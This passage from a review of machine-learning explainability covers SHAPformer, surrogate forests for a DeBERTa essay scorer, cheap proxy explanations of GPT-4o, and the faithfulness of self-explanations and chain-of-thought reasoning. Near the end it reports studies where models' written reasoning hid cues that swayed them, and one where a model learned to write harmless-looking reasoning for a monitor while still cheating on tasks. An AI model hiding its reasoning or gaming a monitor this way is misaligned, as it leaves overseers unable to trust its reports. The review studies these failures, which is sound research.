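| SHAPformer | 0.60 | 0.73 | 21.9 |

SHAPformer is about 800 to 1,000 times faster than PermutationSHAP on the real data and 50 times faster on the artificial data. Most of this comes from grouping, since WindowSHAP is 134 to 143 times faster than PermutationSHAP. On the real data, masking increases the speed by a further factor of about six to eight. SHAPformer's explanations take less than a second only on the real data, which have 13 groups. WindowSHAP was faster than SHAPformer on the artificial data because they have 14 groups, which doubles the number of subsets to 16,384, and required a larger model.

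Hertel and colleagues call the explanations exact because the calculation covers every subset and does not sample background rows. The scores are exact only for whole groups, not single hours, and only for SHAPformer's own masked forecasts. Retraining SHAPformer also changes the scores. Over five runs, the importance of a group varied by 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points on average, compared with 0.4 to 0.9 for the ordinary transformer explained with sampling methods.

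Masking had little effect on accuracy. SHAPformer's error was about 1% higher than the ordinary transformer's on demand and 8% lower on prices, but training took two to thirteen times as long. The extra training time is worthwhile for a grid operator who needs to explain thousands of forecasts, but the method doesn't help someone who has to explain a model already in use.

Hertel and colleagues could compute the correct importance scores for the artificial data from the rule that generated the series. SHAPformer's scores were off by 1.6 percentage points on average, compared with 5.4 for WindowSHAP, 8.0 for PermutationSHAP and 11.1 for KernelSHAP. The correct scores account for the fact that some inputs contain information about others, which favours a method that withholds inputs over one that fills them in independently.

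Hertel and colleagues argue that SHAPformer's explanations are true both to the model and to the data. Given two identical inputs, A and B, SHAPformer would learn to forecast from either one, so each would score 0.2, as with deletion. Unlike deletion, masking obtains all these outputs from one fixed model. But when both inputs are present, that model could still use only A, in which case an error in B would not affect the forecast, even though B scores 0.2. The scores accurately reflect how the model responds when inputs are withheld, which can differ from how it responds when their values change.

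This distinction also affects the results on real demand. SHAPformer's explanations give the most importance to past demand, while PermutationSHAP and WindowSHAP, applied to the ordinary transformer, give more weight to hour of day and day of week. Hertel and colleagues attribute the difference to what the two models learned, but the explanation methods also remove inputs differently. Applying WindowSHAP to SHAPformer would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

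## An essay-scoring transformer explained through a random forest

Analysts can explain TabPFN in terms of blood measurements or study hours because those are its inputs. An essay-scoring transformer takes tokens as inputs, and scores for single tokens can't express a quality such as how well an essay's sentences connect. In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) instead described each essay with 61 readable features and trained a random forest as a surrogate to predict the transformer's scores from those features. They then computed Shapley values for the forest. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data.

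### Two stages and two measures

Students in Grades 6 and 8 wrote the essays in response to three prompts, with about 12,700 essays for each prompt. Human scorers had rated every essay on two traits, Expression (development, organisation and style) and Conventions (grammar, mechanics and usage).

In the first stage, Hemenway and Wolfe trained six models to predict the human scores, one for each combination of prompt and trait. All six were versions of DeBERTa, a transformer related to BERT. In the second stage, they trained simpler models to predict DeBERTa's scores rather than the human scores.

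Each stage has its own measure of success. For the first, Hemenway and Wolfe used quadratic weighted kappa, which compares DeBERTa's scores with the human ones:

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of responses that received score $i$ from a person and $j$ from the model, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. Because of the square, a disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The six models reached about .78 to .89.

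For the second stage, the measure is the surrogate's fidelity to DeBERTa:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{average squared error of the surrogate}}{\text{variance of DeBERTa's scores}}$$

The surrogate random forest's error on a response is the difference between its prediction and DeBERTa's score. On responses held out from its training, the forest reached an $R^2$ of .81 to .95.

Neither number measures how well the forest predicts the human scores. If DeBERTa gave long essays too much credit, a perfect surrogate, with an $R^2$ of 1, would do the same, and kappa would not increase.

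### Describing an essay in 61 numbers

Software computed the features from each response without using anything from DeBERTa. Some are simple counts and others combine several measurements:

| Feature | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Response completeness | Number of sentences divided by five, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Lexical overlap | Words that two neighbouring sentences share, divided by all the different words in both |
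| Cohesion strength | Lexical overlap combined with the number of sentences |
| Sophisticated words | Words on a fixed list or longer than eight characters |
| Evidence strength | Markers of references to the text, combined with response completeness |
| Word-form consistency | Share of words that are identical to their dictionary form |

The features measure less than their names suggest. A rambling response of twenty sentences gets a completeness score of 1, while a full answer in four sentences gets only 0.8. The feature named for average word frequency measures only average word length. Hemenway and Wolfe call such features proxies and warn that a high score for "analytical sophistication" would not mean that DeBERTa represents anything like it.

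### Four candidate surrogates

An importance score describes the model it comes from. If a surrogate reproduces only a third of the variation in DeBERTa's scores, its most important feature may have little to do with DeBERTa, even if it seems sensible. Hemenway and Wolfe therefore compared the fidelity of four approaches before interpreting any features.

| Approach | What the surrogate receives | $R^2$ with DeBERTa |
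|---|---|---|
| Theory-driven | Average feature values in six groups that the researchers defined | .33–.57 |
| Hierarchical | Average feature values in three to ten clusters of correlated features | .26–.55 |
| Factor analysis | Up to eight factors extracted from the correlations | .43–.86 |
| Random forest | All 61 features separately | .81–.95 |

The first three approaches feed their averages or factors into a linear regression. The random forest has 100 trees, each up to ten levels deep, and it had the highest $R^2$ for each of the six DeBERTa models.

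Hemenway and Wolfe caution that they tested only the forest on new responses, and tested the regressions on the ones used to fit them. But a regression with at most ten inputs, fitted to more than 12,000 responses, can hardly overfit, so its $R^2$ on new responses would be almost the same.

A bigger problem is that averaging can cancel out information. As a text gets easier, its Flesch Reading Ease score rises and its Flesch–Kincaid grade level falls. After standardisation, a difficult essay might score −1.5 on the first and +1.5 on the second, which average to zero. The hierarchical approach deliberately puts strongly negatively correlated features in the same cluster, and Hemenway and Wolfe do not describe reversing any of them before averaging. Part of the forest's lead may therefore come from weak competitors.

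They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the forest did better because it allows curved effects and interactions or because it received all the features separately. A linear regression on all 61 features would help separate these explanations. If it performed nearly as well as the forest, analysts could use a simpler surrogate.

The forest also needs explaining. In *Enhancing Blood–Brain Barrier Penetration Prediction by Machine Learning-Based Integration* (2025), a study of which drug molecules reach the brain, Spielvogel, Schindler and colleagues classed random forests as opaque and fitted decision trees to explain them. Hemenway and Wolfe used TreeSHAP to explain their forest. Their explanation of DeBERTa therefore has two steps, because the Shapley values describe the forest and the forest approximates DeBERTa. Computing the Shapley values precisely does not reduce the error in that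 approximation.

### Features shared by the two traits

Hemenway and Wolfe ranked the features by their average absolute Shapley value on the held-out responses. On the three prompts, Expression and Conventions shared 17, 15 and 18 of their top 20 features. Two random selections of 20 from 61 features would share six or seven on average.

Cohesion strength ranked first in all six forests, and response completeness was consistently near the top. The traits differed more in how much weight the shared features had. Lexical precision, analytical sophistication and expressive range mattered more for Expression, while clause length, readability and control of sentence structure mattered more for Conventions. The rankings use absolute values, so they do not show whether longer clauses raised or lowered a score.

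Students who develop their ideas well often write correct sentences too, so the same features can predict both scores. The overlap can therefore occur even if the two kinds of DeBERTa model distinguish the traits.

### The low rubric match for Conventions

Hemenway and Wolfe next compared the models' most important features with the scoring rubrics, which tell human scorers what to reward for each trait. One researcher had listed in advance which features correspond to which parts of each rubric. For each model, Hemenway and Wolfe took the 15 most important features and calculated what share of their total importance came from features on the list. The share was 90% to 95% for Expression and only 12% to 18% for Conventions.

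Much of this contrast depends on how the researcher classified a few features. Suppose cohesion strength accounts for 60% of the importance in both forests. It counts towards Expression, whose rubric includes organisation, but not towards Conventions. Expression's total would then be at least 60% and Conventions' at most 40%, even if the two forests ranked every feature identically.

The figure for Expression is also high partly because Hemenway and Wolfe designed several of the combined features with the rubrics in mind. They therefore call the percentages descriptive and do not treat them as an independent test of whether the models score the right qualities.

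For Conventions, the paper offers three explanations that its data cannot separate. DeBERTa may rely on broad signs of good writing instead of grammar, the features may measure grammar badly, or the researcher's list may omit legitimate connections. The second is easy to believe, because the grammar check covers only some cases of subject-verb agreement and word-form consistency can even favour mistakes. "She walk home" has a higher consistency value than "She walks home" because "walk" is the dictionary form.

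A surrogate with poor measures of grammar can still have high fidelity if its other features correlate with grammatical errors. Suppose DeBERTa lowers the Conventions score for each grammatical error, and students who write short, disconnected responses also make more errors. A forest could then predict DeBERTa's scores well from length and cohesion, and its Shapley values would attribute the effect of the errors to those features. *How do I fool you?* (2019) demonstrates a deliberate version of this substitution. An explanation can leave out race, use a correlated feature such as zip code instead, and still match a model that relies on race. In a user study, such explanations led experts in law and criminal justice to trust an untrustworthy model.

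Correlation between features also affects their ranking within the forest. Evidence strength contains response completeness, and cohesion strength contains lexical overlap, so the same information enters the table more than once. As with the two identical columns in the TabPFN example, each feature's credit depends partly on which of the overlapping features the trees happened to use.

The low match may also come from the human scorers. If they gave fluent, well-developed essays higher marks for Conventions than the grammar deserved, DeBERTa would have learned to do the same. Fitting a second forest to the human scores with the same 61 features would show whether cohesion also ranks first in that forest.

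### What an R² of .81 leaves out

$R^2$ is a share of variation, which makes errors look smaller than they are. To convert it into score points, take the square root of the part it leaves out and multiply by the standard deviation of the target's scores:

$$\text{typical error}=\sqrt{1-R^2}\times\text{standard deviation}$$

If DeBERTa's scores have a standard deviation of 1, a surrogate with an $R^2$ of .81 has a typical error of about 0.44 points, and one with an $R^2$ of .95 has a typical error of about 0.22. If the errors also follow a bell curve, the weaker surrogate would be off by more than half a point on about one in four of the responses that DeBERTa scores at exactly 3.0, and the stronger surrogate on about one in forty. An error that large would round to a different score.

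The errors may also fall mainly on one group of students. Suppose a surrogate has an $R^2$ of .95 for 95% of students and an $R^2$ of 0 for the other 5%, and that DeBERTa's scores have the same average and spread in both groups. The overall $R^2$ is then

$$1-(0.95\times 0.05+0.05\times 1)\approx .90$$

A reader who knew only the .90 would not suspect that the surrogate predicts nothing about one student in twenty.

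Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured such gaps for small decision trees and generalised additive models, which add up one curve per input. They fitted these surrogates to classifiers that predicted income, bar-exam results, deaths in intensive care and re-offending. Fidelity was the share of people for whom the surrogate and the classifier gave the same answer. On the bar-exam data, when the classifier was a neural network, fidelity for the racial group with the lowest fidelity was up to 13.5 percentage points below the average. On the other three datasets, the shortfall was at most 1.5 points. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smallest, and giving minority groups more weight in the training data did not reliably close the gaps.

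Hemenway and Wolfe measured fidelity separately for each prompt and trait, and suggest that future work look for individual responses on which the forest and DeBERTa diverge. English language learners would be a sensible group to check, because Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, found that both a traditional scoring system and large language models departed from human scores for these students. That finding concerns accuracy rather than fidelity, but an explanation matters most where scores are in doubt. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a single surrogate for all cases can hide differences in how the target model treats different groups, and recommends marking the regions where the surrogate is unreliable.

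Unusual essays are harder to check because few of them appear in a random test sample. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, found that a DeBERTa essay scorer gave inflated scores to essays whose text had been duplicated. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, report that the average change was 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6. In their own system, which uses large language models to judge short answers, repeating each answer once lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82 on a scale from 1 to 5.

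We can't tell from a held-out $R^2$ whether the score predicted by Hemenway and Wolfe's forest would rise or fall if an essay's text were duplicated. Duplication doubles the number of sentences, which would tend to raise cohesion strength, but it also halves the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total). If students rarely submit essays with duplicated text, the forest had almost no examples from which to learn how DeBERTa scores them.

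Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured how fidelity changes away from the training data. He trained a neural network to predict Californian house prices, using only data from the middle 80% of the income range, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate's $R^2$ with the network was about .65 within that range but .29 for the lowest incomes. It was again about .65 for the highest incomes, even though the surrogate predicted the actual prices there better than the network did. Measuring fidelity therefore did not reveal that the network had become less reliable at high incomes.

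A surrogate can also miss what makes the target more accurate. For medical insurance costs, Eshbaugh's network had an $R^2$ of .87 with the true costs, and an ordinary linear regression had .78. A linear surrogate had an $R^2$ of .92 with the network's predictions but only .67 with the true costs. The .67 looks too low, because if both linear models were least-squares fits tested on the same people, a simple linear correction would remove about 85% of the network's remaining error, and a well-trained network shouldn't leave that much correctable error. Even if that figure is wrong, no linear surrogate can predict the costs better than the best linear model, so the network's advantage over .78 must lie in the part that the surrogate leaves out. The same may be true of the 5% to 19% of variation that Hemenway and Wolfe's forests miss.

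### A surrogate for an influenza model

Sometimes the target model doesn't need a surrogate. In *Three-stage interpretability analysis of influenza virus and meteorological correlation in Jiuquan City*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied the weekly share of positive influenza tests in Jiuquan, in north-western China. Their target was SARIMAX, a statistical model that predicts each week from earlier weeks and outside variables, in this case seven weather measures. They fitted XGBoost to its outputs as a surrogate and applied TreeSHAP to the surrogate.

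| Period | SARIMAX's $R^2$ with actual influenza | Importance of temperature | Importance of wind speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before COVID-19 | .52 | 59% | 9% |
| During the pandemic | .04 | 27% | 23% |
| Afterwards | .07 | 46% | 4% |

XGBoost's fidelity to SARIMAX was .81 to .86 across the three periods, but from 2020 onwards SARIMAX itself explained almost none of the variation in influenza. Wang and colleagues recognise this problem and call the pandemic results exploratory, but they still conclude that influenza has moved into a phase in which temperature is the main influence.

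SARIMAX multiplies each weather variable by a fixed coefficient, so an analyst can read its weather effects directly. If the coefficient for temperature were −0.01 per degree, the predicted share would be 0.10 higher in a week ten degrees colder than average. This 0.10 is also the Shapley value of temperature in the weather part of the model, with average weather as the reference point.

The surrogate makes these effects harder to interpret because SARIMAX also uses influenza levels from earlier weeks, while XGBoost received only the weather. Cold weeks tend to follow weeks with a lot of influenza, so XGBoost can use temperature as a substitute for the missing history. TreeSHAP then attributes both the effect of temperature and the effect of that history to temperature. Wang and colleagues describe humidity's effect as slightly nonlinear. SARIMAX's humidity term is linear, so the curve must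 come from XGBoost or from the history it had to approximate.

### Testing DeBERTa directly

The essay study is evidence that, for responses like those in the test sample, 61 simple features are enough to predict most of the variation in DeBERTa's scores, even for Conventions, where the measures of grammar are crude. This is useful to a testing company because it identifies Conventions as a trait whose scoring needs a closer look. A forest trained on the human scores would not support even this claim without a separate check of how closely it matches DeBERTa.

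The random forests don't establish that DeBERTa computes cohesion or ignores grammar. Hemenway and Wolfe state that the forests give no access to DeBERTa's internal representations or computation.

Experiments on the target model could answer some of the questions the surrogate leaves open. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers and scored them with their own system. When they randomly changed 30% of the characters, the average score fell only from 3.11 to 2.98, and at 50% it fell to 1.70. Their test measures skills such as teamwork, so it's good that spelling matters so little, but the same result would be alarming for a model that scores Conventions.

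A researcher could test DeBERTa by adding grammatical errors to a set of essays while keeping the number of sentences and the overlap between them the same. If the Conventions scores dropped sharply, the model would be responding to errors that the 61 features fail to measure. If the scores barely moved, the low rubric match would reflect a real weakness in the model. Showing how DeBERTa's layers turn an error into a lower score would still require interventions inside the network.

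## GPT-4o: explaining a closed language model from outside

GPT-4o is a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. Its weights stay on OpenAI's servers, so users can't inspect its layers or intervene on them, as researchers can with a DeBERTa they train themselves. Users send a prompt and receive an answer, along with the probabilities of candidate tokens if they request them. Gradient methods and relevance propagation need the weights, so outsiders have two main options. They can alter the prompt many times and record how the answers change, as LIME and KernelSHAP do, or they can ask the model why it gave its answer.

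### The price of a thousand queries

Querying GPT-4o with many altered prompts is expensive. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use 1,000 altered copies of the prompt for each LIME or KernelSHAP explanation. Explaining GPT-4o's answers to 50 test questions therefore takes 50,000 queries, which they estimate would cost over $100. At the price they list, $2.50 per million input tokens, $100 would cover prompts of about 800 tokens each, a plausible length for a question that follows several worked examples. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, the same 50 explanations would cost about $1,000.

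Developers often want such explanations to save money, for example by finding which worked examples they can delete from a prompt. But shortening a prompt for $100 may cost more than it saves.

Butler and colleagues reduce the number of queries. Liu and colleagues instead send most of the queries to a small open model and apply the resulting explanation to GPT-4o. One such model is Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 7 billion parameters and runs on a single consumer graphics card. It costs $0.07 per million input tokens, about a thirty-sixth of GPT-4o's price.

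The small model is a proxy that was trained separately, not fitted to GPT-4o's outputs. Liu and colleagues expect it to be informative because earlier research found that language models from different developers often respond alike. They add two checks of this assumption.

### The task-level and instance-level checks

The task-level check compares the proxy's explanations with direct explanations, which an analyst computes from GPT-4o's own outputs:

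1. Draw an input on which GPT-4o and the proxy give the same answer.
2. Compute a direct explanation and a proxy explanation of that answer.
3. Use each explanation to predict GPT-4o's answers to the altered copies. The share of correct predictions is the explanation's fidelity $q$.
4. Calculate $d=q_{\text{proxy}}-0.9\,q_{\text{direct}}$, which is positive if the proxy explanation keeps more than 90% of the direct explanation's fidelity.
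5. Compute a 99% confidence interval for the average of $d$ over the $n$ inputs drawn so far, $\bar d\pm t\,s_d/\sqrt{n}$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of $d$ and $t$ comes from the $t$-distribution.
6. Accept the proxy if the whole interval lies above zero and reject it if the whole interval lies below zero. Otherwise draw another input. A proxy that remains undecided after 50 inputs also fails.

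Suppose direct explanations have an average fidelity of 0.90 and proxy explanations 0.86. Then $\bar d$ is 0.86 − 0.81, or 0.05. If $s_d$ is 0.08, the interval after 20 inputs runs from −0.001 to 0.101, so the check continues. After 25 inputs it runs from 0.005 to 0.095, and the proxy passes.

The instance-level check is much simpler. For each new input, the analyst gets an answer from both GPT-4o and the proxy. If the answers match, the analyst uses the proxy's explanation for GPT-4o's answer too. If they differ, the analyst pays to have GPT-4o's answer explained directly.

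Checking the interval after every new input gives a weak proxy several chances to pass by luck, so the real confidence is lower than 99%. This did little harm in the experiments. On average, 98.9% of the proxies that passed did reach the 90% standard on the full data, and the few that passed wrongly still kept over 89% of the direct fidelity. The check also rejected some proxies that were good enough, about a fifth to a quarter of them with LIME but fewer than one in twenty with KernelSHAP. An analyst can compensate by testing several small models at once, because they can all reuse the same GPT-4o outputs.

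### How well the proxies predict GPT-4o

Liu and colleagues tested 12 models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3, seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 and two of Llama 3.1. The three main tasks were judging the sentiment of 2,210 sentences from film reviews (SST), answering 1,321 multiple-choice questions in five high-school subjects (from the MMLU benchmark), and writing short answers to 200 questions people had typed into Google (Natural Questions). For the written answers, a separate small network measured how similar in meaning each new answer was to the original, which gave LIME and KernelSHAP a number to explain.

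Liu and colleagues report that explanations from Qwen 7B and Qwen 14B keep over 90% of the fidelity of GPT-4o's direct explanations across these tasks and three further datasets, but their detailed results vary more. The table shows how often LIME explanations of other models correctly predicted GPT-4o's answers to altered copies of the input.

| Model that LIME explained | Film reviews | Chemistry, all questions | Chemistry, both models give the same answer |
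|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 26% | 50% | 69% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 81% | 55% | 68% |
| Qwen 3B | 86% | 58% | 71% |
| Qwen 7B | 89% | 59% | 73% |
| Llama 8B | 87% | 55% | 72% |
| Qwen 72B | 89% | 72% | 80% |

The instance-level check clearly helps in chemistry, where it raises Qwen 7B's result from 59% to 73%, but this is probably still too low. The Qwen and Llama models' direct explanations in chemistry had a fidelity of 86% to 90%. If GPT-4o's are similar, the 90% standard requires at least 77%, which none of the small models reaches. An analyst who runs one task-level check on all five subjects together could accept a proxy that is good on average and then use it for chemistry, where it does not meet the standard.

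The 89% for film reviews is also less impressive than it looks, because an explanation that scores every word at zero and always predicts GPT-4o's usual label would probably have a fidelity of about 74%. Qwen 0.5B's explanations predicted its own answers on 99% of the copies but GPT-4o's on only 26%. With two possible answers, reversing every prediction would match GPT-4o on 74%. The likely reason is that Qwen 0.5B gives nearly every altered sentence the same label, while GPT-4o usually gives the other one.

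For GPT-4o mini, the same calculation gives 87%, the same fidelity as Qwen 7B's explanations for that model. An explanation that always makes the same guess could even pass the task-level check, because 87% is more than nine-tenths of any direct fidelity up to about 97%. Direct explanations of the Qwen and Llama models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reached only 86% to 92%. Analysts who use the framework should therefore also compare the proxy with a constant guess.

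### When the proxy saves money

The task-level check itself needs direct explanations, at 1,000 GPT-4o queries each. If it uses $n$ of them, the task has $N$ inputs, the models disagree on a share $r$ of the inputs, and the proxy's price is a fraction $c$ of the target's, the remaining cost is roughly

$$\frac{n}{N}+r+(1-r)\,c$$

of what direct explanations of all the inputs would cost. With 2,210 inputs, 50 direct explanations, 5% disagreement and a free proxy, this is about 7%. With 50 inputs, as in the example that cost $100, a check that needs 20 direct explanations already uses 40% of the budget, and one that needs all 50 saves nothing. The method pays off when an analyst has hundreds of inputs from one task or will explain the same task repeatedly.

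The results for GPT-4o with LIME, as a share of the cost of direct explanations, were:

| Task | Average proxy, paid per token | Best proxy, paid per token | Best proxy, run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 11% | 10% | 7% |
| Multiple choice | 29% | 21% | 18% |
| Short answers | 18% | 13% | 9% |

Savings are smallest on multiple choice. If Liu and colleagues ran one task-level check for all five subjects, it accounts for at most 4 of the 18 percentage points in the last column, and most of the remaining cost would then come from questions on which the two models disagreed. Savings are also smaller for less expensive target models. With GPT-4o mini as the target, paid proxies still left an average of 55% of the cost on multiple choice.

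Liu and colleagues summarise the saving as 88.2%, and in their July 2026 abstract they put the remaining cost at 9.5%. The figures for local models seem to exclude the cost of the user's own computing. For short answers, the remaining costs correspond to whole numbers of direct explanations, such as 19 out of 200 for GPT-4o, with nothing added for the proxy.

### Shortening prompts and removing bad examples

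Liu and colleagues also tested whether the proxy's explanations are useful, meaning whether they help someone achieve a goal. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls this utility and treats it as separate from plausibility and faithfulness.

In one test, the researchers tried to shorten prompts. KernelSHAP scored each worked example, and they deleted the lowest-scoring ones one by one while GPT-4o kept 90% of its original performance. They repeated this 15 times for each of eight question sets. On average, they could delete 60% of the examples with direct explanations, 55% with proxy explanations, and 46% at random. LLMLingua and AttnComp, two methods designed for shortening prompts, shortened them by about 50% each.

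Liu and colleagues say the proxy achieves 91.7% of the direct explanations' performance, the ratio of 55 to 60. But random deletion achieves 76% by the same measure, so the proxy provides only about two-thirds of the direct explanations' improvement over random deletion. That share is highest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 86%, and is only 59% in chemistry.

For the other test, they added harmful examples to the prompt until GPT-4o's accuracy on film reviews fell below 80%, then removed every example with a negative score. Accuracy recovered to 94.0% when the scores came from proxy explanations and 94.2% when they came from direct ones, compared with 87.1% when examples were deleted at random. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the figures were 90.7%, 91.5% and 79.6%, respectively.

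These results justify using the proxy to edit prompts, since a developer can measure GPT-4o's accuracy after each edit and undo a bad one. They are weaker evidence of why GPT-4o gives its answers. A misleading example probably harms many models, so a proxy can identify it without otherwise resembling GPT-4o. An attack that works only on GPT-4o would not change the proxy's answers, so the proxy's explanations would miss the harmful examples.

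### Agreement without shared reasons

Two models can give the same answer for different reasons. Both might call "The cast is great but the film is dull" negative, one because of "dull" and the other because reviews with "but" in the middle tend to end negatively. The instance-level check can't detect this difference, but the task-level check can, because removing "but" would change only the second model's answer. However, the task-level check measures only an average over a sample, so an analyst can't rely on it to explain one rejected loan application.

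*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski et al., 2026) examines when an open language model can be used to explain a closed one. It concludes that agreement on predictions is not enough to justify applying findings about one model's internal mechanisms to the other. So even a proxy that passes both of Liu and colleagues' checks supports claims only about which parts of the input affect the output.

The instance-level check also excludes the answers that may interest users most. People pay for GPT-4o because it succeeds where small models fail, but on those inputs the proxy disagrees with GPT-4o, so the analyst must pay to explain GPT-4o directly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that small and large models may diverge on complex reasoning tasks. They suggest fine-tuning the proxy to match the target, which would make the proxy a surrogate.

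All twelve models date from 2024. The leading models of 2026 are harder to explain this way because many write long reasoning before they answer. At GPT-4o's output price of $10 per million tokens, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would add one cent to each query, or $500 to a set of 50,000 queries. The framework also estimates GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities of its first output token, which is not possible when the answer comes after the reasoning.

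### Asking the model to explain itself

A self-explanation, the model's own written account of its answer, takes one query instead of 1,000, but it may not be true. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help an observer predict what the model will do next.

One study turned seven tables of data into short descriptions, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon resign. Each of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered questions and explained its answers. A second language model then predicted how the first would answer a similar question about a real case that differed in at most two features, for example a patient of a different age. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The test used 7,000 pairs of questions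 and five predictors.

Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If the predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is 0.06/0.20, or 30%.

Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models explained themselves better, but the commercial models showed no clear relationship between size and explanation quality. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they replaced the explanations written for users with the models' step-by-step reasoning.

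Mayne and colleagues also gave the predictors explanations from other models that had given the same answer to the same question. These helped less than the model's own explanations, even when the other model was stronger. This gives reason to doubt the instance-level check, which assumes that a model with the same answer can stand in for the target. The evidence is indirect, since Mayne and colleagues compared written explanations and Liu and colleagues compared word scores.

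Some self-explanations are worse than none. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in 7.7% of cases for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which would kill the four men.

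When models predicted income, a change in education made a highly misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changes in sex, race or age made no difference. These results don't support the idea that models mainly conceal their use of sensitive characteristics.

Predicting behaviour on related inputs tests fidelity rather than faithfulness, so a high NSG doesn't show that an explanation describes the model's computation. An explanation with a high NSG is still useful to someone who wants to know what the model would do with a slightly different patient.

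### Written reasoning as evidence

In the position paper *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the reasoning a model writes before its answer, known as a chain of thought, can't serve as an explanation unless other tests confirm it. They require the written steps to affect the answer, the answer to depend on those steps and not on something unmentioned, the text to cover every important cause, and the reasoning to be sound.

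Researchers have tested whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding a cue to the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. In one experiment, they arranged the options in example questions so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern on new questions, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%, but their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. In another experiment, the prompt contained a suggested answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

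Researchers have also looked for steps that don't affect the answer. A model may miscalculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 in the next line without mentioning the error. Some of the calculation must have taken place outside the text. In other experiments, researchers deleted steps from a chain of thought and found that the answer stayed the same. This result is harder to interpret, because the model would not normally write reasoning with those steps missing.

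Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 on chain-of-thought methods. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety argument would fail if the written reasoning did not reflect the model's computation. This was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers and 14 of the 37 papers on autonomous systems such as self-driving cars.

These findings are compatible with those of Mayne and colleagues, because a model can leave out a planted hint and still state correctly that it gives great weight to a patient's age. The percentages measure different things, so the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet can't be compared with an NSG of 25%. Most of the hint results also come from older models than the ones Mayne and colleagues tested. They object that planted hints stop working as models improve, which leaves such tests with little to measure. Barez and colleagues cite a warning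 that tests of this kind can overstate the problem.

The strongest reason to trust written reasoning is that, on a hard enough task, a model may be unable to reach the answer without writing down intermediate steps, which makes the text part of the computation. Written reasoning is therefore useful for detecting misconduct, since a complicated plan may have to appear in the text. But this benefit depends on training. When researchers at OpenAI rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, the model learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to cheat on its tasks.

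### What users can read in newer models

Even developers are unsure how faithful the reasoning is. Mayne and colleagues quote the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, in which Anthropic states that it has no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

Outsiders often can't read a model's full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares what the main providers disclosed in May 2026, OpenAI gives users a summary of its models' reasoning and the number of tokens it took, but not the full text. Anthropic can return the reasoning in full or as a summary, depending on the settings and the model, but omits it by default for its Fable and Mythos models.

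Summaries complicate the experiments with planted hints. If a summary doesn't mention the hint, a user can't tell whether the model left it out of its reasoning or the summary dropped it. Testing the explanation against the model's answers to altered inputs avoids this problem. If GPT-5.2 writes that a patient's age decided its diagnosis, a doctor can change only the age and submit the case again. If the diagnosis stays the same across a wide range of ages, age did not decide it.

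## Studies that recommend one model and explain another

Some studies recommend one model and explain another, even when the researchers trained the recommended model themselves and, unlike outsiders studying GPT-4o, can inspect it and query it as often as they like. The explained model may be a component of the recommended one, or a weaker model trained on the same labels.

### CyberShield's random forest

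In *CyberShield analytics*, Chowdhury and Al Imtihan (2026) built a detector that classifies network flows (records of single connections) as attacks or normal traffic. Each record has 67 columns. They recommend a stacked ensemble, in which nine models, including a random forest, XGBoost and a small neural network, each estimate the probability that a flow is an attack. A tenth model, the meta-learner, is another XGBoost model that combines the nine probabilities into a final answer.

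Chowdhury and Al Imtihan applied SHAP to the random forest, and integrated gradients and a related method, DeepLIFT, to the neural network. Their abstract mentions "representative base learners", and they explain elsewhere that the analysis covers the components, not how the meta-learner combines them. But when they describe how security analysts would use the system, they write that SHAP identifies the features "driving the alert". The ensemble raises the alert, and the random forest, which SHAP explains, may have classified the same flow as normal.

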